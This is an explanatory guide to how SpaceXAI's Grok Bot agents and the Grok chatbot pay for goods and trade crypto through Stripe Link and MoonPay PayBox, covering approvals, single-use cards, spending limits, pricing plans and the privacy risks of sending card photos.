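# How Grok Bot and Grok buy things and trade crypto for users

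## What Grok Bot is and how it gained ways to spend money

Grok Bot is a service for handing computer work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own by browsing, typing and calling other software. SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX, launched it on 11 August 2026. SpaceXAI also runs Grok, an older chatbot available on grok.com, on the social network X and in its own apps. At the end of August, both products gained a way to spend a user's money. Grok Bot can pay through Link, a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe, and Grok can pay through PayBox, a wallet for AI assistants from the crypto payments company MoonPay.

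SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) describes a "website builder" Bot that builds a site, buys the domain name and puts the site online. A user who has connected Link can let the Bot pay for the domain. The Bot asks Link for permission to spend up to a stated amount at that seller. If the user approves, Link issues a single-use card, a virtual card number for one approved purchase that charges the user's real card or bank account.

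MoonPay's *PayBox Comes to Grok, Bringing Payments to More AI Conversations* (2026) describes how users can buy and trade crypto through Grok. A user types "onramp $100 into PYUSD" in a Grok chat, and Grok prepares a purchase of PYUSD, a stablecoin, which is a crypto token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The user can then type "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL" to trade it for SOL, the Solana network's token, whose price moves freely. Before any money moves, the user approves with a passkey, a cryptographic login stored on a phone or computer and unlocked with a face, a fingerprint or the device's code. The tokens stay in a self-custodial wallet, where the user, not a company, controls the power to sign transactions. Grok does this through a connector, which lets an AI assistant call an outside service's functions.

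### Many Bots, one computer

A user creates a Bot by giving it a name and a job, then messages it from a phone or desktop as they would a colleague. Each Bot has its own conversation and memory. It works on a cloud computer with a browser, files and a command line, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), Bots sign in to the user's existing tools, including websites that have no clean interface for software, and check with the user when something needs approval. A Bot can also watch a user do a job once, save the steps as a routine and run them unprompted the next time.

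Grok Bot comes with a paid subscription. At launch, this could be a SuperGrok plan, for the Grok chatbot, or a Cursor plan. Cursor is a coding tool that now shares a subscription and a support operation with Musk's company. It announced the launch on its forum in *Introducing Grok Bot*.

The developer Copes (2026) explains in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, drawing on the company's documentation, that each user gets one persistent cloud computer, a managed Linux virtual machine, which all of that user's Bots share. Each Bot has its own screen, so two can work in different windows at once, but they all use the same files, browser cookies, signed-in sessions and command-line credentials. One Bot can therefore pick up a file that another has made, or use a shop account that the user opened for another. Giving the shopping to a separate Bot does not stop the user's other Bots from using the same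 shop accounts.

SpaceXAI's launch material heavily emphasizes trust. The testimonials come from people inside the company, and one of them, from sales, describes handing over a workflow and letting it run without verifying or reviewing the result. These accounts are weak evidence of reliability because nobody outside the company measured anything. Skipping review also fits poorly with the payment features that followed, where the user's review of each charge is the main control. Users who have learned from the rest of the product to stop checking its work will have to start checking again when it makes purchases.

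### Grok Bot and Grok are different products

Copes tells readers not to confuse Grok Bot with the chatbot inside X, and the warning is needed. The names differ by one word, one company makes both, and one subscription now covers both. Yet the company itself keeps them apart: in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), Grok is the product for chat, voice, images and video, while Grok Bot supplies "AI teammates that get work done". (SpaceXSI is the company's newer name, on which more below.)

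In practice, Grok Bot differs from Grok in that each Bot has its own computer, on which it can open a shop's website, fill in the address form and type a card number. Grok works from a conversation and reaches outside services through connectors, which SpaceXSI added to Grok's web and phone versions on 6 May 2026. According to SpaceXSI's dated list of announcements, Grok has also been able to run a job on a schedule or when an email arrives since July. Because Grok can now act as well as answer, users can tell which product they are using by looking for named Bots.

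The two payment services line up with the two products as follows:

| | Grok Bot | Grok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it is | Agents on a cloud computer | Chatbot |
| Payment service | Link, from Stripe | PayBox, from MoonPay |
| Announced for | US online purchases | Crypto trades, flights, restaurant tables |
| User approves | Each charge, in Link | Each transaction, with a passkey |

Stripe confirmed the first pairing in September by naming Grok Bot among the agents whose payments Link helps power. MoonPay's set-up instructions for the second pairing start on the connectors page of grok.com and don't mention Grok Bot.

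News coverage makes the difference between the Grok chatbot and Grok Bot harder to see. *X’s AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (Grigera Naón, 2026) correctly places PayBox in the chatbot, but presents the launch as buying crypto on social media and as part of a race among AI agents. A reader who has just heard of an agent called Grok Bot could easily confuse it with the chatbot. MoonPay adds to the confusion by saying that PayBox equips "an AI agent".

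Grok Bot may be able to use PayBox as a custom plugin, but this is unconfirmed. MoonPay has users connect PayBox by pasting in the address of an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard through which AI systems call outside services, and Cursor describes Bots as using "connectors and MCP where available". However, that phrase does not show that Grok Bot accepts a server the user chooses, or that PayBox's sign-in and passkey approval would work from there. Neither MoonPay nor SpaceXAI has announced the combination. A user who moves money into PayBox may therefore find that a Bot cannot spend it.

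### One company, three names

The company was called xAI at the start of 2026. SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February, on undisclosed terms (Fortune, 2026). Musk first used the name SpaceXAI in May, when he said xAI would stop being a separate company, and the name formally changed five months after the purchase, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). The August announcements about Grok Bot therefore use the name SpaceXAI.

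The third name followed President Donald Trump's directive that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of AI, according to *Musk to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI after Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push* (Sunil, 2026). *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that Musk said on 4 October that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. He gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026), so the exact day of the switch is hard to determine. The company's news page used the new name by early November, and the footer of its subscription announcement now names "SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC".

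The company also added the new name to summaries of older posts, including one from May, five months before Musk proposed it, so the name on a page doesn't reliably show how old the page is. Outsiders have been slow to adopt the new name. *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing* (Parvez, 2026) still used SpaceXAI on 8 November. Anyone looking up a help page or a charge can treat xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI as the same business.

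### What access costs

Since 12 October the company has sold Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid features of X together as The X Subscription. Parvez called the range of plans that include Grok Bot a "jumble".

| Tier | Price per month | Usage allowance | Grok Bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $0 | Limited | Not in the tier's description |
| Plus | $8 | Base | Not in the tier's description |
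| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus | Included |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus | Included |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus | Included |

Premium is the cheapest tier with good evidence of Grok Bot access. SpaceXSI says it combines the benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+, which together used to cost $90 a month. SuperGrok and Cursor Pro had included Grok Bot since August. CostBench's price tracker, *All Grok Plans & Pricing*, also lists Grok Bot under Premium but not under Plus. SpaceXSI's announcement promises Plus subscribers more use of Grok and Cursor without mentioning Bots. The feature comparison on SpaceXSI's pricing page has a row for Grok Bot, so anyone considering the $8 plan can check there before paying.

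Those prices exclude tax. People who already had SuperGrok, Cursor or X Premium may keep their old plan, price and features, or switch and receive a partial refund, so two users with the same Bots may pay different amounts. SpaceXSI says Grok and Cursor share a pool of usage but doesn't explain how a Bot's work counts toward it. Copes lists usage that "disappears faster than expected" among Grok Bot's common problems. When a Bot spends an hour looking for a cheaper product, that hour uses some of the user's allowance, in addition to the price of the product.

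### How the payments arrived

Grok Bot and Grok each connected to an existing payment system within three weeks of Grok Bot's launch. Neither system was built for Musk's company. Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes for purchases by AI agents in April 2025, as Grigera Naón recounts, and the crypto exchange Coinbase followed in May with x402, a standard that lets software pay for online services in stablecoins. Stripe opened Link, which has more than 250 million users, to agents in 2026, and Meta's personal agent, Muse, also uses it.

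Grok Bot launched in beta on 11 August for desktop computers and iPhones. Only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium, three of the more expensive plans, could use it. Businesses could join a waiting list.

Access widened within about two weeks. A post of 21 August extended Grok Bot to SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and every Cursor Teams plan. In the company's news list, a post with the same title is dated 26 August and names SuperGrok and Cursor Pro instead. The company seems to have lowered the plan requirement twice in a week and used the same headline both times.

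Some Bots were evidently handling money before Grok Bot had a wallet. The post of 21 August, a week before the arrangement with Link, included a website builder that buys a domain and a customer-support Bot that connects to a business's payments provider and issues routine refunds within the owner's policy. A Bot that can operate a browser in which the user is signed in can also, in principle, press "buy" wherever the shop has a card on file. Link gave Grok Bot its own payment method, with a limit and an approval attached to each purchase, which is safer than a saved card in an open browser session.

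Purchases through Stripe Link began on 28 August. Copes's guide, updated that day, has a section on letting a Bot buy something with Link. The next day the company announced a tighter connection between Grok Bot and X, which did not make it easier to tell the agent from the chatbot on X.

MoonPay announced PayBox in Grok on 31 August. Grigera Naón reported that the service was available globally, unlike the US-only purchases Grok Bot had gained three days earlier. PayBox also offered a wider range of transactions, including swaps, flights, restaurant bookings and lending through Kamino, a crypto lending platform on Solana.

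The announcements after August did more to widen access to Grok Bot than to expand its ability to make payments. Businesses got access on 3 September, with two free weeks for enterprise customers of Grok and Cursor. 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI expands Grok Bot to iPad as access expands to cheaper plans* reported that the product reached Android and the iPad around the same time. Team Bots followed on 28 September, letting a user share one Bot, with its files and apps, among colleagues.

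No later change to either payment feature is on record up to December 2026. SpaceXSI's list of announcements shows none through mid-October. The additions in Grok Bot 1.3.0 that Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) highlighted on 29 November were handoffs between agents in Slack, support for the recruiting software Ashby, and blind copies on email drafts. Small changes may have gone unannounced, and both wallets belong to other companies, which can change their terms without a new version of Grok or Grok Bot.

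## Choosing how the bot pays

Grok Bot can pay an online store in four ways. It can use a single-use card from Link, a method SpaceXAI has announced. It can stop at the checkout while the user takes control of the cloud computer and types in a card, as SpaceXAI's documentation describes. It can charge a card the user has already saved with the store, because it can use the user's signed-in accounts. According to a post by Elon Musk, it can also read the number from a photo of a card sent in the chat.

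With all four methods, the Bot spends the user's own money. The methods differ in who handles the card number and what must happen before the Bot can pay.

| Method | Who sees the real card number | Where it may be stored | Approval before the charge | What a thief could do with a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-use card from Link | Link | Link | User approves the amount in Link | Spend up to the approved amount, if the Bot has not yet paid |
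| User takes control and types | The store, possibly the Bot | Store account, cloud browser | User presses the pay button | Use the card at many stores until the issuer blocks it |
| Card saved with the store | The store | Store account | Grok Bot's own checks | Order from that store through the open session |
| Photo of a card | The Bot, its AI model and the store | Conversation, cloud computer, company servers | Grok Bot's own checks | Use the card at many stores until the issuer blocks it |

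### A number that works once

With Link, the Bot never receives the user's real card or bank number. The user connects the Bot through OAuth, a standard way to grant access without sharing a password, as described in Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. At checkout, the Bot enters the single-use card's own number, security code and expiry date.

The Bot receives a working card number and a billing address, which is presumably the user's own. Link tells users that it never shares their payment details with the agent or the merchant, which is true of the underlying card. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, an agent that retrieves these details carelessly can leave them in its transcripts and logs. Stripe therefore tells developers of hosted agents, which run on a company's servers as Grok Bot does, to write the details to a file. SpaceXAI has not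 said publicly whether Grok Bot does this.

The card works only once, so after the purchase the address is the only thing worth stealing from an old log. Between approval and payment, someone who read the card number could spend up to the approved amount. In Stripe's sample data, the card expires twelve hours after the spend request. A user who changes their mind can disconnect the Bot in the Link app, which makes any card it still holds expire.

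Users approve a purchase in Link with a face scan, fingerprint or passkey, not a password. If the price rises after approval, the Bot has to ask again. Link may refund up to $500 for a charge that went through without biometric approval, on top of whatever the user's bank offers. With the other payment methods, users seeking a refund can rely only on the store, the card issuer and Musk's promise of compensation.

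Link restricts agent payments by country, card and amount, so some people need another method. Stripe says agent payments are available to US and Canadian customers, Link's own list adds Mexico, Japan and Singapore, and SpaceXAI announced the feature only for US purchases. Some cards that work in an ordinary Link checkout are ineligible for agent payments, and users cannot raise the spending limit Link sets.

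### Typing the card in on the Bot's computer

According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the Bot should hand control to the user for passwords, passkeys, two-factor codes, CAPTCHAs and payment confirmations. The user opens the Agent Computer panel, takes control, completes the step, then returns control and tells the Bot to continue.

This is the best of the four methods for checking the order itself. The user sees the store's checkout page, which shows what is actually in the basket, the delivery address and the total, and presses the button personally. In Link, the user reads a description written by the Bot, which may repeat a mistake the Bot made when reading the product page.

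The drawback is that the real card number passes through a browser on a cloud computer hosted by Cursor. Each cloud computer keeps its browser sessions, and anything saved in the browser, on a persistent disk. If the browser or the store offers to remember the card, the user should decline. xAI doesn't say whether the Bot can still see the screen while the user has control, so it is safer to finish the payment and leave the checkout page before returning control to the Bot.

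Two other features are poor substitutes. The Bot can show a "secure secret request", a masked box whose contents stay out of the transcript and away from the AI model, but only for connections that support it. It can also show a form in the chat and copy the answers into a web page. xAI's examples for the form are logins, checkout addresses and phone numbers, not card numbers, and xAI does not promise in its description that the form hides its contents.

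Users who type the card in themselves also have to be available at checkout. If a Bot reorders printer paper overnight, it can't complete the purchase until the user wakes up and enters the card.

### A card the store already has

When a store already has the user's card on file, the Bot may not need any card details. The checkout page usually shows only the last four digits, so the Bot does not see the full number and cannot leak it.

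A thief who got into one of the Bots' shared browser sessions could use the store account to order goods and perhaps send them to a new address. Only some stores ask for the security code or a password again when the address changes. Because the damage is limited to one store, the loss is smaller than with a stolen card number, though it could still be considerable at a large marketplace.

No payment company asks the user to approve such a purchase, so any approval step comes from Grok Bot. In the Auto-review settings, a user can add an "Ask first" rule for purchases, which always stops a matching action, even if another rule allows it. Without such a rule, much depends on Auto Review, in which a separate AI model examines risky actions before they run. The company recommends using Auto Review alongside firmer limits because it relies on a model's judgment.

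The approval card in the chat offers "Always allow" beside "Allow once". Choosing "Always allow" can save a rule that lets later purchases through unless the reviewing model stops them for another reason. Personal rules apply to only one desktop installation, so a user who installs Grok Bot on a second computer has to write them again there.

Signing out of the store after shopping removes most of the risk, but deleting the Bot doesn't, because the store session stays on the shared computer.

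### Musk's advice to photograph the card

On 10 October 2026 Musk recommended a simpler method to his followers on X. He wrote that to buy something, they only had to photograph their credit card and put the picture in the chat, and the Bot would look for the best deal and order it. The next day he posted that he had asked the Bot to find and order the most fun LEGO Star Wars kits for young children, and he attached a screenshot of the completed order (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Tries to Convince Followers to Let Grok Control Their Credit*).

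Musk hid none of the order details he posted to his more than 240 million followers. The fullest list is in Ginzburg's article for the Israeli site ynet, *Musk asked Grok to order him Lego, and exposed his personal details* (2026): a delivery address in Austin, a separate billing address, an email address, the order number and the last four digits of an American Express card. The order was for five items and came to $241.34, a figure also given in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026). When a security account on X accused him of broadcasting his home address, Musk replied that he receives mail there but doesn't live there. Ginzburg pointed out that the people who open that mail could still be at risk.

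The mockery had started with Musk's advice to shop with Grok by photographing a credit card. Thibault Sottiaux, an executive at rival OpenAI, replied that he might as well put his card right there, and posted a picture of a made-up card with his name on it, according to ifeng's *Musk says you can shop with Grok by photographing your credit card* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Gives Financial Advice To 'Take a Picture of Your Credit* (2026) reported jokes, privacy warnings and complaints that the safeguards were unclear.

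People then claimed to have used the details to tamper with the order. A user called Enderman posted screenshots that supposedly showed LEGO's customer-service bot cancelling it, but Musk said the order stood. Somebody else claimed to have revived it, added 400 more and changed the delivery address. Nobody has confirmed either story, and both may be jokes. The method is still plausible, because support desks tend to ask for an order number and an email address. A thief can't buy anything with four digits of a card, but an order confirmation may be enough to change or cancel the order.

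The episode is weaker evidence against card photos than the headlines suggest. The details leaked because Musk published them, which he could have done after paying any other way. It also isn't clear that he used a photo. Landymore took the order as a demonstration of the advice, but the screenshot is equally consistent with a card that Musk typed in or had on file with LEGO. Ginzburg noted that the screenshot doesn't show whether Musk had to approve the payment.

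### What happens to a card photo

The better argument against Musk's method is that it conflicts with xAI's own documentation. *Grok Bot security* says the Bot hands the computer to the user at payment steps "rather than typing credentials", but with Musk's method the Bot types them. The Bot also types a card number in a Link purchase, but that number is useless afterwards and the user has already approved the amount. A card photo gives the Bot a number that keeps working, and no outside party checks with the user unless the card issuer does. The documentation describes how the Bot should behave but doesn't mention a block on card photos, so a user can't rely on the Bot to refuse one.

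A photo can also reveal more than the buyer intends. American Express usually prints its security code on the front of the card with the number, name and expiry date, so one photo can show everything an online store asks for. Many other cards have the code on the back, so the Bot would need a second photo or a typed code.

As of early December 2026, SpaceXAI has not published how it handles, stores or deletes card photos. Its two guides to Grok Bot's security don't mention them. The guides do tell users to keep passwords and one-time codes out of ordinary chat, and a full card number seems no safer there.

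Some press coverage has relied on the wrong privacy policy. Ginzburg cited xAI's policy for the Grok chatbot, under which the company may keep uploaded images and train models on them, and removes deleted conversations within 30 days, with some exceptions. Grok Bot instead follows the user's Cursor account settings and Cursor's terms, and those settings determine whether xAI may train on the data. xAI says its outside model providers don't keep prompts or outputs, though they may store material that their safety checks flag. Grok Bot itself requires data storage, which users can't turn off. xAI's cleanup instructions cover routines, signed-in websites, connectors, files, Bots and the whole account, but not how to remove a single picture from a conversation.

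The company's record with other uploads gives some reason for caution. In July 2026 its coding tool Grok Build, a different product, was found to be uploading far more data than it needed. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes. Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded until then, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The promise doesn't cover card photos, which he invited people to send three months later. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reports that in November a flaw in the same tool exposed data from thousands of users and from the company itself. Grok Bot has also leaked data. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the exposure of an executive's bank balances to the computer that a user's Bots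 share. Every Bot the user has could open a card photo saved as a file on that computer.

Most of the arguments for sending Grok Bot a photo of a card apply equally to typing the card in on the Bot's computer, which leaves no picture behind. The photo takes seconds and needs no Link account, so it can serve people whose country or card Link doesn't accept. Shoppers already give their card numbers to dozens of stores, card issuers routinely reverse fraudulent charges, and there is no record of a theft traced to a photo sent to Grok Bot. Unlike typing, the photo lets the Bot pay while the user is away, but it does so by removing the step where the user would have looked at the order.

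Someone who still wants that convenience can limit possible losses by photographing a prepaid card, or by giving the Bot a virtual card number from their bank with a low spending limit. Someone who has already sent a picture of their main card can delete any copy from the Bot's files, but only getting a replacement card from the issuer will stop the old number from working.

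## Making a purchase with a single-use Link card

Stripe opened Link to AI agents in April 2026 so that an agent could buy from ordinary online shops. Payment systems designed for software to use already existed, but most shops still took cards. Stripe built the agent wallet on its card-issuing service so that shops wouldn't have to change anything.

Grok Bot gained the feature four months later. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot Desktop Stable* (2026), an entry in an independent log of software releases, lists virtual cards among the additions in version 0.30.0 of the desktop app. The entry is timestamped 2:49 a.m. UTC on 29 August. In the US it was still the evening of 28 August, the day purchases through Link began.

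A user connects Link once and then approves each purchase separately.

### Which countries and accounts qualify

Stripe's and Link's pages differ on which countries qualify. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*, an overview for developers, lists two, while Link's help article lists five. Another version of Link's website describes the wallet as "currently available in the US", with a waiting list for everyone else. Nous Research's *Stripe Link CLI Skill*, a set of instructions for an agent called Hermes, also describes it as US-only. Stripe probably started in the US and added countries faster than it updated its websites, but this is a guess because none of these texts gives a date for any country.

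The US is the only country where all the evidence indicates that Grok Bot can make purchases with Link. Link warns that a card's eligibility can depend on the agent platform, the account's country, and the card's issuing country, brand and currency. A Link account opened in Canada or Japan might therefore meet Link's own rules but still not work in Grok Bot. Stripe also lets customers buy from sellers outside the listed countries, but SpaceXAI hasn't said that a Bot can do so.

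Availability depends on the country where the user created their Link account. Someone who opened an account in London and then moved to Chicago will see "Not available in your region", and changing the address on the account won't help. They need to open a new Link account with a US phone number, address and payment method.

The user also needs a plan that includes Grok Bot. xAI's *Frequently asked questions* settles the doubt about the $8 Plus plan, which doesn't.

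### Connecting Link to Grok Bot

Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* describes the set-up in three steps: download the agent's app, tell the agent to make a purchase, and choose Link as the payment option. The app to download is Grok Bot, which is separate from the Grok chat app.

A user can also connect Link before shopping. xAI's *Use the computer and apps* gives a general procedure for connecting apps and names Link among the wallets a Bot can use. Combined with Link's own instructions, the steps are:

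1. In Grok Bot, open "Connect apps", find Link and add it, or follow the "Connect" card that a Bot shows in the chat.
2. Choose "Authorize", then sign in to Link or create an account.
3. Give Link identity details and a card or bank account.
4. Set up a passkey.
5. Authorize the connection between Grok Bot and Link.
6. Check that Link appears under "Installed" in Grok Bot.

xAI allows about ten minutes to finish signing in to an app. A new Link user may need longer, because Link can ask for a Social Security number or other proof of identity. Creating the Link account first, outside Grok Bot, avoids a race against the clock. Link can also ask for this proof later, when the Bot tries to make a purchase, and the Bot then has to send a new request once the user has supplied it.

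The passkey isn't optional, because the user will need it to approve purchases.

At the authorization step, the user grants Grok Bot a token, a digital key that lets it send requests to the user's Link account. The permissions requested on the screen are worth reading. Vellum, another AI assistant that connects to Link, requests two permissions, one to create single-use cards and payment tokens and one to read the name, email address and phone number in the user's Link profile. Grok Bot may request different ones. Link can also give agents a user's bank balances and past transactions so they can advise on spending. Grok Bot doesn't need this financial data to buy a pair of shoes, and a user who sees it requested on the screen can refuse.

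Once the user connects Link, every Bot on the account can use it. Even a Bot that the user created to sort email could send a spend request, although the user would still have to approve it. The token stays on a server run by Cursor and never reaches the Bots' shared computer, so someone who broke into that computer could not copy it.

### Telling the Bot what to buy

Link's sample instruction, "Buy a large blue shirt from SSense," gives the size, color and shop, which is about the minimum. Stripe's *Creating Payment Credentials*, a set of instructions for agents, tells them to find out the size, color and shipping options before asking for money, because otherwise the user may not recognize the purchase. If the user's instruction leaves these details out, the Bot has to ask or guess.

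The user should also say "pay with Link", because a Bot can pay in other ways. According to xAI's documentation from November, it can also use Shop Pay, X Money, a card that the user enters in a secure form, or a card saved in Vault, Grok Bot's store for logins and cards. xAI says a Bot can see a Vault card's full number and security code, and can pay with it without asking for separate approval each time. If a user has both a Vault card and a Link connection and doesn't say which to use, the Bot may make the purchase without any approval.

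Stripe tells agents to ship goods to the default address in the user's Link wallet and charge the default payment method, unless the user chooses otherwise. Someone who last used Link to send a present to a relative may want to check which address is the default.

A fuller instruction might read: "Buy these trail shoes in size 10 with standard delivery to my home address, for no more than $145 in total. Pay with Link." The Bot may misread or forget this price cap because it is only part of the conversation. The limit that Link enforces is the one in the spend request.

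### Card, shared payment token or Link pay token

Before asking for money, the Bot has to find out how the seller takes payment, because Link can issue three kinds of credential and the wrong one will not work.

The virtual card is the default, and an agent uses it wherever a shop has an ordinary card form.

A shared payment token is for sellers with no checkout page, such as an online service that charges software for each request. The agent asks for the service and receives a reply with status code 402 ("payment required"). If the reply lists Stripe as a payment method, the agent gets a single-use token from Link and sends it with a second request. In *Creating Payment Credentials*, Stripe tells agents not to continue if the reply doesn't list Stripe, so the wallet as described there can't pay a service that accepts only stablecoins through x402.

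A Link pay token is for shops whose checkout runs on Stripe and accepts Link. These checkouts contain a hidden field for AI agents. When the agent enters the token there, a saved payment method replaces the card form and Stripe fills in the billing and shipping addresses, so the agent only has to submit the payment. This avoids typing errors and confusing forms, and no card number appears anywhere. The token lasts for up to 30 minutes.

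The pay token seems to be the newest of the three. Stripe's launch post in April mentions only cards and shared payment tokens. *Creating Payment Credentials* still tells agents to use a card at Stripe checkouts, but the current developer guide recommends a pay token there. Meta's agent Muse already checks out directly at the more than one million businesses that accept Link, according to Stripe, and uses a single-use card elsewhere. Stripe has not described Grok Bot as working this way, and the release log lists only virtual cards. A Grok Bot user can therefore expect a card in most cases, and the rest of the procedure assumes one.

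### A request for $131

Stripe's guide for developers works through the purchase of a pair of running shoes. The shoes cost $120 and shipping costs $11, so the agent asks for $131. Its request contains:

| Field | In the example | Required for a card? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | 13100, in cents | Yes |
| Description | Trail running shoes, which the customer chose after comparing three options | Yes, at least 100 characters |
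| Seller's name and web address | Example Store, with the address of the shoes | Yes |
| Line item | Running shoes, one pair at $120 | No |
| Totals | Subtotal $120, shipping $11, total $131 | No |

Link treats the amount in a request as a binding maximum, so a shop can charge less. The description, line items and totals help the user understand the request on the approval screen. Stripe also lets Link restrict a card to one currency and one seller. But Link tells users that they are approving only the proposed amount, and the approval still counts if the Bot buys a different product by mistake.

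Because of the 100-character minimum, an agent has to write a sentence or two instead of "shoes", but what it writes doesn't have to be useful. Stripe's own example is well over the minimum and doesn't include the size or color of the shoes. An agent can put those in a line item, which has optional fields for a description, a product code, a picture and a web link.

An agent can also attach an identifier to the request so that it can safely try again. Suppose the connection drops just after the Bot asks for $131, and the Bot can't tell whether Link received the request. If it sends the request again with the same identifier, Link returns the original request instead of creating a second one, so the user doesn't approve the same purchase twice.

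### Three spending limits

The $131 also has to fit within per-transaction, daily and 30-day limits. Neither Stripe nor Link publishes the amounts, but Link says they vary with the user's purchase behavior and the agent.

Stripe lets an agent look up each limit, how much the user has spent, and how much remains. Some users may have no limit in one of the categories. A user can ask Grok Bot for these figures before it starts shopping, but SpaceXAI hasn't said whether the Bot can retrieve them.

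Suppose, using invented figures, that a user may spend $500 per transaction, $500 per day and $2,000 in 30 days, and has already spent $400 today. The $131 request is under the transaction limit, but only $100 remains for the day, so the purchase has to wait until tomorrow. If the user had already spent $1,900 in the past 30 days, waiting a day might not help, because only $100 would remain under the 30-day limit too. Link's help article says that a user's limit "resets daily", but that can only be true of the daily limit.

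### Approving the request

Link notifies the user, who opens and approves the request in the Link app or on Link's website. Muse users can approve the total inside their chat with the agent. Stripe hasn't announced in-chat approval for Grok Bot, so Grok Bot users should expect the request in Link.

Grok Bot may also show its own approval card, which users can easily confuse with Link's approval. Grok Bot's card requests permission for an action, while Link's approval releases the money. Even after a user presses "Always allow" in Grok Bot, Link still requests approval for each purchase, although it now also advertises budgets that a user can approve in advance.

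If a purchase began with a chat message, Grok Bot's approval card stays open indefinitely, but a Link request expires. Stripe says the user has 30 minutes to respond, and Link says the same in its instructions for making a purchase. Further down the same help article, however, Link says a request expires after ten minutes.

The ten minutes may come from the time limits in Stripe's developer guide. After sending a request, an agent repeatedly checks with Link whether the user has answered. Stripe's sample command checks every two seconds, up to 300 times, for a total of 600 seconds, or ten minutes. The default timeout is also 600 seconds, which Stripe notes is shorter than the approval window. An agent that follows the sample therefore stops checking after ten minutes, while the request stays open for another twenty. The request can then appear to the user to have expired.

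The evidence thus better supports a 30-minute limit for the request, but it's safer for the user to approve it within ten minutes. SpaceXAI hasn't said how long Grok Bot keeps checking for approval. If someone approves after 20 minutes, the Bot may have stopped checking, and nothing will happen. They should ask it to check the existing request before asking it to start again.

Stripe gives every spend request one of ten states:

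| State | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Created | The agent has prepared the request but hasn't asked for approval |
| Pending approval | The user hasn't answered yet |
| Requires action | The user has to fix something, such as a missing payment method |
| Approved | The user has said yes and the card is ready |
| Submitted | The payment is in progress |
| Succeeded | The payment went through |
| Failed | The payment didn't go through, and the agent can't reuse the request |
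| Denied | The user said no |
| Expired | The user didn't answer in time, or the agent didn't use the card in time |
| Canceled | The agent withdrew the request before completing it |

A request that goes smoothly moves from "pending approval" to "approved", "submitted" and "succeeded". The status "requires action" can appear at almost any point and doesn't mean that the bank has refused. The user's bank may want an extra security check (3D Secure), and the same request continues once the user completes it. Other problems that trigger this status, such as an unverified identity, require a new request.

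Stripe tells agents that if a user denies a request, they should inform the user and not retry that request. The Bot can still create a new request, so it helps if the user also tells the Bot why they said no.

### When tax raises the total

Stripe's example leaves out sales tax. Suppose the shop adds 8% tax to the price of the shoes, but only on the last page of the checkout. The $9.60 in tax raises the total from $131 to $140.60. The user approved only $131, so the card can't cover the purchase.

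The Bot can increase the amount of the existing request if the user has already approved it and the card is still unused. It sends Link the new total of $140.60, not the $9.60 difference, and asks for approval again. It can correct the line items at the same time, so the user sees where the extra money goes. Once the user approves, Link raises the amount available on the same card.

If the Bot tries to charge $140.60 without doing this, Link marks the request as needing a new authorization. The Bot then has to create another request for the correct amount, which the user also has to approve. The user approves twice in both cases, because if an agent could add $9.60 for tax by itself, it could also add $96, and the amount on the approval screen would no longer limit the charge.

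Link doesn't guarantee that it can raise the amount. If it can't, the original request stays valid for $131, which won't cover the higher price. Stripe advises canceling the request and starting over.

The Bot can usually avoid the problem by working out the full price first, including tax and shipping, as Stripe instructs agents to do. But some checkouts don't show the tax until the buyer has entered card details. The Bot needs a price to get a card, so at these checkouts it has to get a second approval once it sees the full price.

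A Bot could also ask for $145 at the start to allow for tax. The shop would still take only $140.60, and the user would approve once. But the user would be approving $14 more than the Bot could account for at that point, and the shop could raise its price by several dollars without anyone noticing. That may be acceptable when the tax is small, but the Bot should pad the request only if the user's shopping instruction allows it.

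### What the Bot sees of the card

The Bot never sees the user's real card, only the single-use one. In Stripe's sample, the card's printed expiry date is June 2029 because checkout forms are built to take a date like that, but Link stops accepting the card twelve hours after the agent creates the request. A user who finds an old card number in a conversation therefore doesn't need to worry that its printed expiry date is still years away.

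Stripe tries to keep even this short-lived number away from the AI model. When an agent looks up an approved request, Link leaves out the card details unless the agent specifically asks for them. Stripe advises agents to have the details written to a file, in which case the output shows only the card's brand, last four digits and expiry date.

Stripe hasn't always given this advice. *Creating Payment Credentials*, labeled version 0.0.1, instructs the agent to print the card's full details and copy them into the checkout form, masking the number only when showing it to the user. An agent that followed these instructions exactly could still leave card numbers in its transcripts.

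The file also protects the number less than it seems to, because something still has to copy the number into the shop's form. A small program could do this without the model seeing the number, but if the model opens the file and types the number itself, the number is back in its working text. Stripe's tool lets only the computer account that created the file read it, but on Grok Bot's computer every Bot can see the same files. SpaceXAI hasn't explained how Grok Bot gets the number into the form, so it is safest to assume the Bot sees the one-time number.

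### From hold to final charge

As soon as the user approves the request, and before the Bot pays for anything, Link places a hold on the user's real card or bank account for the full amount, $131 in the example. A hold reserves money without moving it. On a debit card, it usually reduces what the user can spend elsewhere, even if the Bot never completes the order.

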